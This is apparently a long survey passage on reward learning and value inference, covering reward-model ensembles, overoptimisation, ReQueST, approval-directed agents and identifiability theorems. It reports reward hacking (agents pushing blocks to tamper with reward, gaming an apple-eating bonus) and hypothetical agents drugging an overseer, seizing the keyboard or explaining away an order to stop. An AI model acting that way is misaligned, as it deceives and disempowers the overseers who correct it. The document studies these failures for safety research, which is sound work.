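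Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against one of the newer reward models and added a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, although its score on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. The bias against uncertainty may explain it, since leaving out an admission of doubt both shortens the answer and raises the reward.

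Lamparth and colleagues prove that testers can't detect this problem from a fixed set of test outputs, even if they know the true reward of each one. A fix that works, one that moves the bias elsewhere and one that goes too far can all get the same test results, because they differ on the outputs the newly trained policy will produce. None of the 30 published fixes the researchers surveyed came with the evidence needed to tell these cases apart. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward model, then checking for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

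### Using uncertainty instead of a list of faults

Designers who can't list every fault might still find out where the reward model is unreliable. One way is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores r₁ to r_k of its members:

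- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- the worst member's score, min(r₁, …, r_k)
- the mean minus a variance penalty, mean − λ × variance, where this λ sets how much disagreement counts

In the following example, five reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst member | Mean with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
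| Off the subject, but overrated by one model | 5.0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.61 |
| Padded and empty, but overrated by all | 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the wrong one and both cautious rules pick the right one. If the third answer is available, all three rules pick it. The worst-member rule is similar to the worst-case planner in inverse reward design. The rule also requires the members to share a zero point for each prompt. Comparisons don't provide one, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero.

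A Bayesian reward model is a more direct version of the same idea. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes it as learning a posterior distribution over the network's weights instead of a single setting. In principle, the spread of scores under that posterior shows how uncertain the scores remain given the data, but an exact posterior over millions of weights is infeasible to compute, and approximations may fail far from the data. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this could affect both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network to see how much its output changes.

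An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computation to run as a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, such as one shared network with several small output layers, or a single model made by averaging the weights of several. But members that share most of a network can also share more of its mistakes.

### How much ensembles help

Coste and colleagues ran an experiment like Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs the researchers reversed 25 per cent of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

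| Method | Correct labels | 25 per cent of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with an ensemble: gain in final gold score over single models | Up to about 30% | Up to about 75% |
| Overoptimisation under the mean | None seen | Yes |
| Overoptimisation under the worst-member rule or variance penalty | None seen | None seen |

These figures cover up to 12,500 candidates. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it completely also required a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score.

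Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human comparisons and used larger models to judge the results. Some of their ensembles, like those of Coste and colleagues, varied only the seed for the final training on comparisons. Others also varied the seed for pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns from general text. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, a judge model rated the chosen output above one from the original policy in 85.3 per cent of cases with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with ensembles that shared pretraining, and 90 per cent with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately.

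The ways of combining scores performed similarly, and the mean was usually at or near the top. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found much the same in a small test on mathematics questions. Five judges together chose slightly better answers than one, but no rule for combining them clearly beat the mean. The benefit of combining models has therefore held up better than the advantage Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules.

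Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models didn't stop the policy from exploiting some faults that every member shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, lists rose from about 8 per cent of answers in the comparison data to roughly 50 per cent of the assistant's answers. Lists had been equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the comparisons gave no overall reason to favour them. Summaries doubled in length under the ensemble and copied longer passages from the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

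The two studies may differ because of who supplied the labels. Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and judge the results, so none of its biases could count as errors. When human raters supply the labels, a separate judge can count their biases as errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation with a judge that had never seen the comparisons than with one trained on them.

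### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose the errors of J reward models have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ. Averaging the models then reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four real models was worth about 1.5. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and any independent mistakes in those scores look like an error that the whole panel shares.

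They also prove that scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If five models all give an answer a score of 2, its quality may be 2, or it may be 0 with every model scoring it 2 points too high. The scores and the disagreement between models are the same in both cases. The result holds for any number of models and any rule for combining their scores.

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, using the average judgement of four models from different families as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The judges were general language models answering a question about each solution, not reward models trained on comparisons. But the problems had known answers, so the overoptimisation could be measured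 without a gold model.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that ensembles of reward models reduce the problem. If a reward model is close to the true reward on the original policy's outputs, gains measured by one carry over to the other. Averaging the models' scores helps if it brings the result closer to the true reward. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models but leaves any error they all share.

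Newer methods account for uncertainty when training the policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) attaches an estimated error range to each score and gives uncertain scores less influence. It reports less reward hacking on three datasets. The method sets the ranges by conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out examples. The standard guarantee for conformal prediction assumes that new cases resemble those examples, an assumption that optimisation tends to break. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several kinds of uncertainty-aware reward model by how accurate their predictions are and how well their stated uncertainty matches their errors.

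### What disagreement can detect

An ensemble of reward models can detect a wrong goal if the comparisons don't rule it out and training leads some members to it but not others. Eisenstein and colleagues observed such differences. Their reward models agreed less about the policy's outputs as reinforcement learning went on, especially if they had been pretrained separately. When members differ in this way, an answer that exploits one member's fault gets a low score from the rest.

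Disagreement within an ensemble can't reveal a wrong goal that every member learns, just as five networks might all sort stars from moons by position. Changing the seed doesn't push networks towards different rules, but Lee, Yao and Finn's method does. Disagreement also doesn't show whether any member has learned the intended goal. Theorists have proved that low error on the comparisons doesn't ensure low regret for the resulting policy.

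Mistakes in the labels are a separate problem. If raters consistently prefer answers that flatter them, a perfect Bayesian learner that treated the labels as correct would become more certain that flattery is good with each comparison.

Designers therefore need evidence from outside the ensemble. For mathematics, they can use an answer key, though a capable agent may find a way to satisfy the check without solving the problem. For other tasks, they can ask people to compare the policy's new outputs, then retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate from their reinforcement-learning curve that splitting the same total distance d into k such rounds would raise the final gold score by β × d × ln k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test. New comparisons could correct an excess of lists, because raters can see that a list is unhelpful,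 but not a fault that raters fail to notice.

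## Asking people about imagined situations and single actions

People can judge situations that have never happened, so designers can ask them about cases that no recording could supply. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski uses such judgements in a third scheme for the bridge builder, human hypothesis evaluation. It extends model-utility learning by having people give feedback on the hypotheses the system is considering. The system tries to anticipate that feedback when choosing between hypotheses. Demski isn't sure exactly how this should work, but suggests having people classify made-up examples, such as bridges in worlds without labellers.

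### Why a made-up case can do what a recording cannot

Labelling a real case makes it one of the recorded cases, so no real case can be evidence against the recorded-cases goal. The system could instead describe a world in which a bridge crosses a river and nobody has ever recorded or labelled anything. A person would say that this counts as a bridge, which fits the intended goal but not the recorded-cases goal, since that world contains no training examples.

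The person's answer is also a label, but it exists in the real world, and the goal classifier takes the imaginary world as its input. To keep the recorded-cases reading, the learner would need its own list of imaginary cases and their answers. Suppose the learner allows a 1 per cent chance that any answer is wrong. Each imaginary bridge that people accept then favours the intended goal by a factor of 99, or 6.6 bits. Thirteen such answers would outweigh the 81 bits by which 10 mistakes in 1,000 labels earlier favoured the recorded-cases reading.

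However, the learner could adopt a hybrid goal that means "the recorded cases" wherever a record exists and "a standing bridge" everywhere else. In the real world, where a record exists, an agent with this goal would behave as badly as before. Designers would therefore also need imaginary worlds in which a record exists but is wrong.

| Imaginary situation | A well-informed person's answer | Intended goal | Recorded-cases goal | Hybrid goal |
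|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge in a world without labellers | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A screen showing a bridge, in a world without labellers | no | no | no | no |
| A screen that labellers in that world recorded as a bridge | no | no | yes | yes |

The hybrid could survive the last row by referring only to the real world's record, but each such exception makes it longer.

People's answers are only as good as the system's descriptions. People therefore have to be able to understand its explanations of what it has learned, a problem that Demski calls "its own pandora's box". A system that described only what an onlooker would believe, like the human simulator in the SmartVault, would hide the differences that people need to judge.

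### ReQueST: a system that composes its own questions

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) built a working system for asking people about imagined behaviour. They designed their method, ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), to learn rewards safely and with few questions, and did not address the recorded-cases problem.

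A generative model first learns from recorded behaviour how situations begin and how actions change them. It can then produce sequences of events that never took place. A user labels each step in these sequences as good, unsafe or neutral, and a reward model, made up of four networks, learns to predict the labels. This repeats until the user is satisfied with the reward model. Only then does an agent use the two models to plan its actions in the real environment.

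Four criteria determine which sequences the user sees:

- Sequences on which the members of the ensemble disagree most.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal behaviour that the reward model overrates.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger that ordinary behaviour rarely produces.
- Sequences that differ most from those the user has already labelled.

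For each criterion, the system looks for the sequence τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ × ln p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how well the sequence meets the criterion, p(τ) is its probability under the generative model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be.

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. The few good positions in the first demonstrations lay up and to the right of the start, so the reward model extrapolated that positions even further in that direction, past the goal, were also good. The second criterion selected positions in the far corner, and the user labelled them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent had acted on it.

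Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods in which users are asked only about behaviour produced in the training environment. The users were programs with access to the true rewards.

| Task | Difference between training and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 5 to 9 in training, 0 to 4 in the test | ReQueST was substantially more accurate |
| Reaching a goal on a map with a trap | The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test | ReQueST recognised all unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap. The other methods recognised none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time |
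| Driving in a video game | None | ReQueST did better, partly because the other methods rarely asked about unsafe driving |

The first two tasks gave ReQueST an advantage. Its generative model had been trained on all ten digits, and the researchers had programmed the rules of movement on the map, so its questions could cover test situations that were absent from the other methods' training. When the researchers tested the reward models under training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and sometimes worse. The driving game is better evidence, since its training and test conditions were the same. In that game, choosing questions by the four criteria also clearly beat asking about random sequences from the generative model.

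The best value of λ varied by task. On the map, ReQueST worked only when its queries could use any position, whether or not it was realistic. In the driving game, loosely constrained sequences were incomprehensible even at high values of λ, so the researchers started each sequence from a real situation and kept it close to what was possible under the generative model.

This trade-off would be a problem for Demski's scheme. A model trained on recordings of the real world would assign a very low probability to a world without labellers, so a high λ would exclude the cases the scheme needs. With a low λ, people might not understand what they were seeing.

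### Human contractors in a 3D world

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. The agent saw a simulated 3D arena through a first-person camera and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In the other, the distance between two red blocks set the reward signal, so the agent could tamper with its reward by pushing a block.

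Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arenas while trying to avoid accidents, which produced the recordings used to train the generative model. Contractors spent another 10 person-hours judging imagined clips. They drew a curve under each clip rather than choosing one of three labels. The curve rose as the agent neared an apple and dropped to the minimum near an edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and another 200 showed behaviour that the current reward model rated very high or very low.

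In the arena with open edges, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell off in about half its attempts. A standard reinforcement learner, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell more than 900 times in training even in the best case. ReQueST's training had 3 to 20 times fewer accidents, all of them caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring.

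The contrast was sharper in the arena with the blocks. The standard learner pushed them as far apart as possible, which fixed its reward at a high level until the end of the episode, and it barely did the task. Only ReQueST produced agents that could do the task. Their reward came from the contractors' curves instead of the blocks, so pushing a block didn't raise it. But the instructions had told the contractors that touching the blocks was bad, and Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may find ways to tamper that people can't recognise.

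### When the imagined world is wrong

The generative model often made mistakes. Apples appeared and disappeared, and the predicted reward fluctuated with them. Long sequences sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. If the first frame didn't show the red blocks, the model put them in arbitrary places. Contractors had instructions to score a frame 0 if they couldn't tell what was happening, and to treat a partly visible apple as absent if they were unsure. The labels therefore reflected the generative model's faults as well as what people wanted.

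Some agents also exploited a rule the researchers had added by hand. Because the curves rewarded being close to an apple, the best strategy would have been to stand next to one without eating it. To prevent this, the rule gave a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, which was supposed to mean that the agent had eaten the apple. Some agents instead walked up to an apple, turned sharply away, then looked back and did it again. The reward model scored one image at a time, so it couldn't distinguish an apple the agent had eaten from one that had left its view. Asking about imagined events did not prevent this sensor-level error, because the reward model's input was still a camera image.

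In principle, designers could test the finished agent inside the generative model before releasing it into the real environment. Rahtz and colleagues couldn't do this because their model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the "real" arena closely enough. Instead, they chose the reward model's settings based on how well agents performed in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible in a real-world application.

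A generative model may also never produce some kinds of event, so nobody is asked about them. To test a version of this problem, the researchers removed every recording that contained an accident and repeated the training. The agents were about as safe as before, possibly because contractors had also given bad scores to places near an edge or a block. Some dangers have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where nothing is wrong until the robot lets go.

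### Judging one action at a time

An agent can also rely on people's judgement of what it is about to do. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which predict how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and take the action with the highest predicted rating. They don't plan ahead to collect as much approval as possible.

Demski presents this as a way around the hard problem of wireheading, in which an agent gains by changing what people want. Suppose an overseer would rate a day of honest bridge-building at 0.6. The agent could instead drug the overseer, who would rate the drugging at 0.1 today but everything at 1 from tomorrow.

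| Choice | Rating today | Ratings on the next nine days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 each | 6.0 |
| Drug the overseer | 0.1 | 1 each | 9.1 |

An agent that maximises total approval over ten days uses the drug. An approval-directed agent compares 0.6 with 0.1 and builds the bridge. This works only if the agent predicts how the overseer, as they are now, would rate each action. If it instead predicted how a drugged overseer would rate having been drugged, it would also use the drug.

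Christiano's *Act based agents* groups this design with imitation and with learning a user's short-term preferences, because all three concern what the user wants done now. A chess player may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game or to live a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent would work from the more immediate of these preferences.

Christiano thinks such agents can work with a rough model of people. Even a very vague understanding of humans is enough to predict that a user would not approve of being killed. Many slightly wrong models would also lead the agent to ask the user what to do and to avoid manipulating them, which gives people a chance to correct its remaining mistakes. *Abstract approval-direction* adds that designers might not have to settle what it means to pursue a goal rationally before they build the agent.

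### Whether predicted approval is just another score

An approval-directed agent still picks whatever a learned predictor rates highest, so it may pick actions that the predictor overrates. Rating single actions limits how far it can search for such errors. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, the agent compares 10 ratings at a time, while an agent that chooses among whole plans could search through 10²⁰ plans. But this advantage depends on how much a single action contains. If one action is a complete computer program, the agent again has a vast number of options.

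As Christiano reports it, Yudkowsky's objection is that the predictor might infer that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, get their utility function slightly wrong, and then predict approval for something disastrous, such as killing the user. Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of. He thinks the real question is to what extent the error seems so obvious only because we are humans predicting other humans.

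The agent could also learn the wrong meaning of "approval". If it learns from typed ratings, it may take approval to be whatever number gets typed. Christiano concedes that a belief like "I will seize the keyboard and reward myself for it" could then become self-fulfilling, although he thinks the agent has no intrinsic incentive to seize the keyboard.

Demski also worries that act-based agents would be less competitive, because a system that plans ahead has obvious advantages over one that doesn't. Christiano accepts that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. He hopes people will use them to improve their own judgement, so that overseers and systems become more capable together. Overseers could work more slowly than the system, perhaps taking a few days to evaluate a decision it made in seconds.

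### Byrnes's reassessment

Christiano planned to build such agents through Iterated Distillation and Amplification, in which people and AI assistants together produce judgements that train the next, more capable assistant. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doesn't expect this to work very well, but thinks approval direction may be worth keeping without it.

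Byrnes begins with Demski's two concerns. Nobody could inspect every plan an AI considers, because a single person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and an AI would describe its plans in terms people can't read. The overseer inside the agent therefore has to be a learned substitute, which may differ from the real person. It also has to judge ideas that the real person has never heard of. In Byrnes's invented example, an AI designing new technology might consider "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", which a copy of today's overseer would not understand.

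Byrnes then argues that people sometimes behave like approval-directed agents. Suppose Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers this plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and that makes the plan unattractive. Because Alex judges the plan by this imagined reaction before he acts, the real Hugh's later approval doesn't count in its favour. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward, and suggests that designers might build something similar into a brain-like AI.

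If this account is right, a capable mind can work this way, but it may not do so reliably. Alex might still deceive Hugh if other considerations outweigh his pride. Byrnes also notes that Alex is guided by what he believes Hugh values, which raises the problem of the learned substitute again. Byrnes says he has no plan for turning the idea into a safe AI.

One reader suggested that people have the same problem when they rely on approval. The cleverest people may go into mathematics because others can check their results there, while philosophy and long-term strategy get less attention. If so, the human example doesn't show that the competitiveness problem is solvable. Byrnes replied that he meant only that people can take pride in traits a cartoon character would admire, even though the character can't supervise their research. The reader answered that nothing would then correct the imagined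 approval if it drifted away from what is good. Byrnes responded that he studies such cases to learn how motivation works, not to copy them directly into an AI.

Another reader asked whose approval an AI would care about. Many copies of one system might come to seek each other's approval instead of people's, and the group's values could then drift.

### Feedback at every level

In Demski's later proposals, people evaluate hypotheses about how a system learns goals, as well as hypotheses about the goals themselves. *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts from the premise that no type of feedback is completely trustworthy. People will mislabel some examples of good and bad, and if they also show the system how to draw conclusions, some of those lessons will be wrong too. Designers therefore cannot write down, at any level, a perfect measure of success for the system to optimise.

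For the bridge builder, feedback at the lowest level would be a label such as "this is a bridge". At the next level, a person might say that labels based on a single photograph deserve little weight, and at the level above that, they might say how to judge such rules. People can comment on only a few of these levels, so *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* argues that the system has to apply what it learns at one level to others. People should also be able to say how sure they are, and the system should be able to reinterpret their feedback later, in case it was systematically biased.

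The same post calls for process-level feedback, which lets people object to how the system reached an answer. For the bridge builder, people could reject a classifier that gives correct answers by tracking which cases somebody labelled.

A system that can reinterpret feedback might explain away an order to stop. *Recursive Quantilizers II* acknowledges this tension. It requires that people can always correct a system that has gone wrong, and that the system can completely reinterpret feedback using a rich model of what people mean. Demski thinks the post's design could plausibly achieve both.

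In 2024 Demski restated the aim as "complete" feedback, meaning that a trainer can give feedback on any of the system's hypotheses. In ordinary reinforcement learning, no reward can count against the hypothesis that whatever the trainer will reward is good. With complete feedback, the trainer can mark that hypothesis as wrong. The system should also learn to distrust any feedback it would get by manipulating people. Demski considers this necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a hypothesis with enough influence at the start could still manipulate the trainer into reinforcing it.

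One reader doubted that such corrections would last. If a trainer's correction makes a system's predictions worse, and training keeps adjusting the system to predict the world well, the system may learn to get around the correction. People also need to see a hypothesis before they can reject it. Demski says the proposals are for the system one would want to build if the tools for looking inside it already existed.

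## What data cannot determine about a goal

A learner with unlimited recordings, comparisons or rewards could still be unable to work out what people want. Several theorems show when this happens, each for a particular kind of data and set of assumptions. Designers therefore need to know which further assumption, or which other kind of data, would avoid the problem.

### One behaviour, many pairs of planner and reward

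*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person's behaviour using a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The person's policy π is p(R).

The learner sees only the person's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows all of π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. The learner still has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R.

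Suppose a builder who finds a damaged bridge always repairs it. We can define a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the builder would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The table shows this function paired with a rational planner, and two other pairs of planner and reward function that lead to the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for repairing | Reward for walking away | How the planner chooses | Action |
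|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Repair |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Repair |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and follows π | Repair |

The same construction works for every other situation, so the three pairs predict the same behaviour everywhere. The indifferent planner would also behave this way with any other rewards in place of the zeros. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

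More realistic accounts of a person also have a mirror image. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p with −R gives the same policy as p with R. For example, if a builder wants bridges to stand but tends to underestimate loads, the mirror image is a builder who wants bridges to fall but is very bad at making them fall, and a system that acted on this account to help the builder would demolish bridges.

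An agent's behaviour doesn't fully determine its reward function. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no choices in any environment, so behaviour can't distinguish the doubled rewards from the originals. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve most of the other ambiguity.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the intended one

When there are too many hypotheses, learners usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns a program for a pair into a program for the policy. Another short instruction turns a program for the policy into a program for any of the three pairs in the table.

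Suppose the shortest program for the builder's behaviour has a million bits and each of these conversions takes 100 bits. No pair that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding a 100-bit conversion would then give a program for the behaviour shorter than a million bits. Each of the three pairs needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The intended pair can therefore be at most 200 bits shorter than any of them.

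The mirror image of the intended pair is also about as simple as the original, because a program only has to add two minus signs. The two can still differ greatly in probability, since under a prior that halves with every extra bit of program length, a difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. But simplicity doesn't guarantee that the intended pair is the more probable one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is much longer than the three in the table, because it has to record how people go wrong. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what people want has to separate such effects from real preferences. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person's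 judgement can change with the order of the questions. The policy doesn't specify which effects to separate out or what counts as rational, so somebody has to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the intended pair is just "0". The theorem therefore covers only languages in which the conversions are short. This restriction seems fair, since inventing a language that favors the intended pair would require already knowing that pair.

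Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem, because some pairs of the wrong kind still score as very simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex also fails. It rules out the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the rational one in the rest.

### Assumptions about how people go wrong

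The theorem rules out inferring a goal from behaviour and simplicity alone, but a learner that assumes more could still succeed. People often agree about what somebody else wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation.

The usual assumption that people are noisy optimisers excludes both the indifferent and the anti-rational planner, but it also excludes the systematic mistakes that real people often make. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a weaker assumption, and mention a method that starts with a noisy optimiser and adapts it to fit someone who is systematically irrational.

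How wrong a learner's assumption about behaviour can be before it leads to a wrong goal depends on the kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an error to be harmless under the standard models of behaviour. For example, a learner that thinks a noisy optimiser is twice as sensitive to reward as it really is will infer rewards half the true size, which is harmless because they lead to the same plans.

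A wrong assumption about patience can do more damage. Suppose someone counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value and so takes 6 today over 10 tomorrow. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will infer that tomorrow's reward is worth less than 6.7 to them. Given a later choice between that reward and one worth 8 on the same day, it will wrongly pick the 8. The 2026 guarantees by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues also depend on assumptions of this kind.

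Even the intended pair might not be safe to act on. If a person pursues R imperfectly, an assistant that maximises R gains by taking over their decisions or turning them into a perfect maximiser of R. Armstrong and Mindermann say their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity, which would count against doing either.

### Speech, brains and other values

The policy π covers everything a person does, including how they answer when designers ask what they want. The anti-rational builder also says "I want bridges to stand". Such answers therefore help a learner only if it assumes that people mostly mean what they say and are mostly right about what they want.

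This assumption came up in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about learning a utility function that would let a system serve people better than they could serve themselves. A reader proposed that the system first learn how a person wants their life to go while they are still working out their values, and then learn those values only from lives that go that way. The essay's author replied that this assumes people may be mistaken about anything except how they want their lives to go. The author thought this better than most such assumptions, but the reader admitted to being "almost certainly" mistaken about how they want their life to go, too.

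Looking inside the person is another option. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls.

| Alice's aim | How she estimates her chance of winning | Her rule |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | From the cards | Call if the chance is above one half |
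| To flatter Bob by losing to him | From Bob's confidence | Call if the chance is below one half |

The two aims give exactly opposite rewards in this hand but lead to the same call. If Alice's decision procedure were a readable computer program, someone could read it to see which aim she had, provided that a variable named "chance of winning" really stood for that. The parts of a brain have no such names, so the learner would have to work out what they represent. Wentworth and Demski describe the same kind of translation problem for world models.

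*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) deals with values that people never get a chance to show. Most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but few have ever demonstrated it. The paper argues that a learner could infer this preference from their concern for their health. In another example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. If having the flu is worth −100 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4, the vaccination is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else from it.

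A learner could predict how Miriam would feel about other ways of avoiding the flu if it understood that this is why she gets vaccinated, but not if it had only recorded that she likes vaccinations. The method extends a few known values to many new cases, but it relies on Miriam pursuing her values sensibly, because an anti-rational Miriam, who acts against her own values, would also get vaccinated if she wanted the flu.

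Designers can also aim for less than a full utility function. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes learning one as difficult and probably the wrong aim. A system that only imitates people doesn't need to separate their goals from their mistakes, but it will copy the mistakes and at best do as well as they do. To do better, it needs some account of those mistakes so that it knows which parts of their behaviour to leave out.

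### Reward functions that fit the same data

Even a learner that knows exactly how people choose will find several reward functions that fit the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data exactly the same. Even unlimited data of that kind cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by such changes, so the reward function is only partially identifiable. This does no harm if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the designers' intended use.

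One harmless change, called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. For example, a robot might drive from a depot to a building site and finish a bridge there, with γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to 10 at the site and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | True reward | Added by shaping | Learned reward |
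|---|---|---|---|
| From the depot to the site | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Finishing the bridge | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| From the site back to the depot | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The learned and true reward functions give the same total for doing the job, even though the learned one rewards reaching the site almost as much as finishing the bridge. The learned total is 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18, and the true total is 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. The robot can't gain extra reward by driving back and forth, because the first return trip cancels the reward for reaching the site. Demonstrations by an optimal or noisily optimal person don't distinguish the two functions. This doesn't harm the designer, because potential shaping leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment.

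Comparisons can reveal more than demonstrations, and Skalse and colleagues find that raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who don't. Suppose a finished bridge is worth 10, half a bridge is worth x, and no bridge is worth 0. Raters who never make mistakes rank the three in the same order for any x between 0 and 10. A robot then has to choose between a plan that certainly produces half a bridge and one that has a 50% chance of producing a whole bridge and otherwise produces nothing. The second plan is worth 5 on average, so the robot should choose it if x is 2 but not if x is 8, and the raters' answers can't show which value of x is right.

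If raters instead make more mistakes when two options are close in value, the learner can estimate the gap from how often raters err. With unlimited comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, it can work out the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This only works if the mistakes follow exactly the formula the learner assumes. Skalse and colleagues' analysis assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which language-model reward models also use. The assumption fails if, for example, raters all slightly prefer the tidier of two answers.

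### When the environment changes

Potential shaping never changes which behavior is best, but some other changes to a reward are only safe in this way in the environment that produced the data. Suppose a robot crane can lift a beam onto a bridge or leave it on the ground, and the job then ends. Leaving the beam is worth 2, lifting it successfully is worth 12, and dropping it in the river is worth −4. In training, the crane succeeds half the time, so lifting is worth 4 on average and a good demonstrator lifts the beam.

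A learned reward function could swap the two outcomes, assigning 12 to the river and −4 to success, and still give lifting a value of 4. It would predict the same demonstrations, so nobody would notice a problem until the crane changed.

| Chance that a lift succeeds | True value of lifting | Learned value of lifting | Value of leaving the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent, as in training | 4 | 4 | 2 |
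| 90 per cent | 10.4 | −2.4 | 2 |
| 10 per cent | −2.4 | 10.4 | 2 |

The robot leaves the beam on the ground when it has a better crane, but keeps lifting beams and dropping them in the river when it has a worse one.

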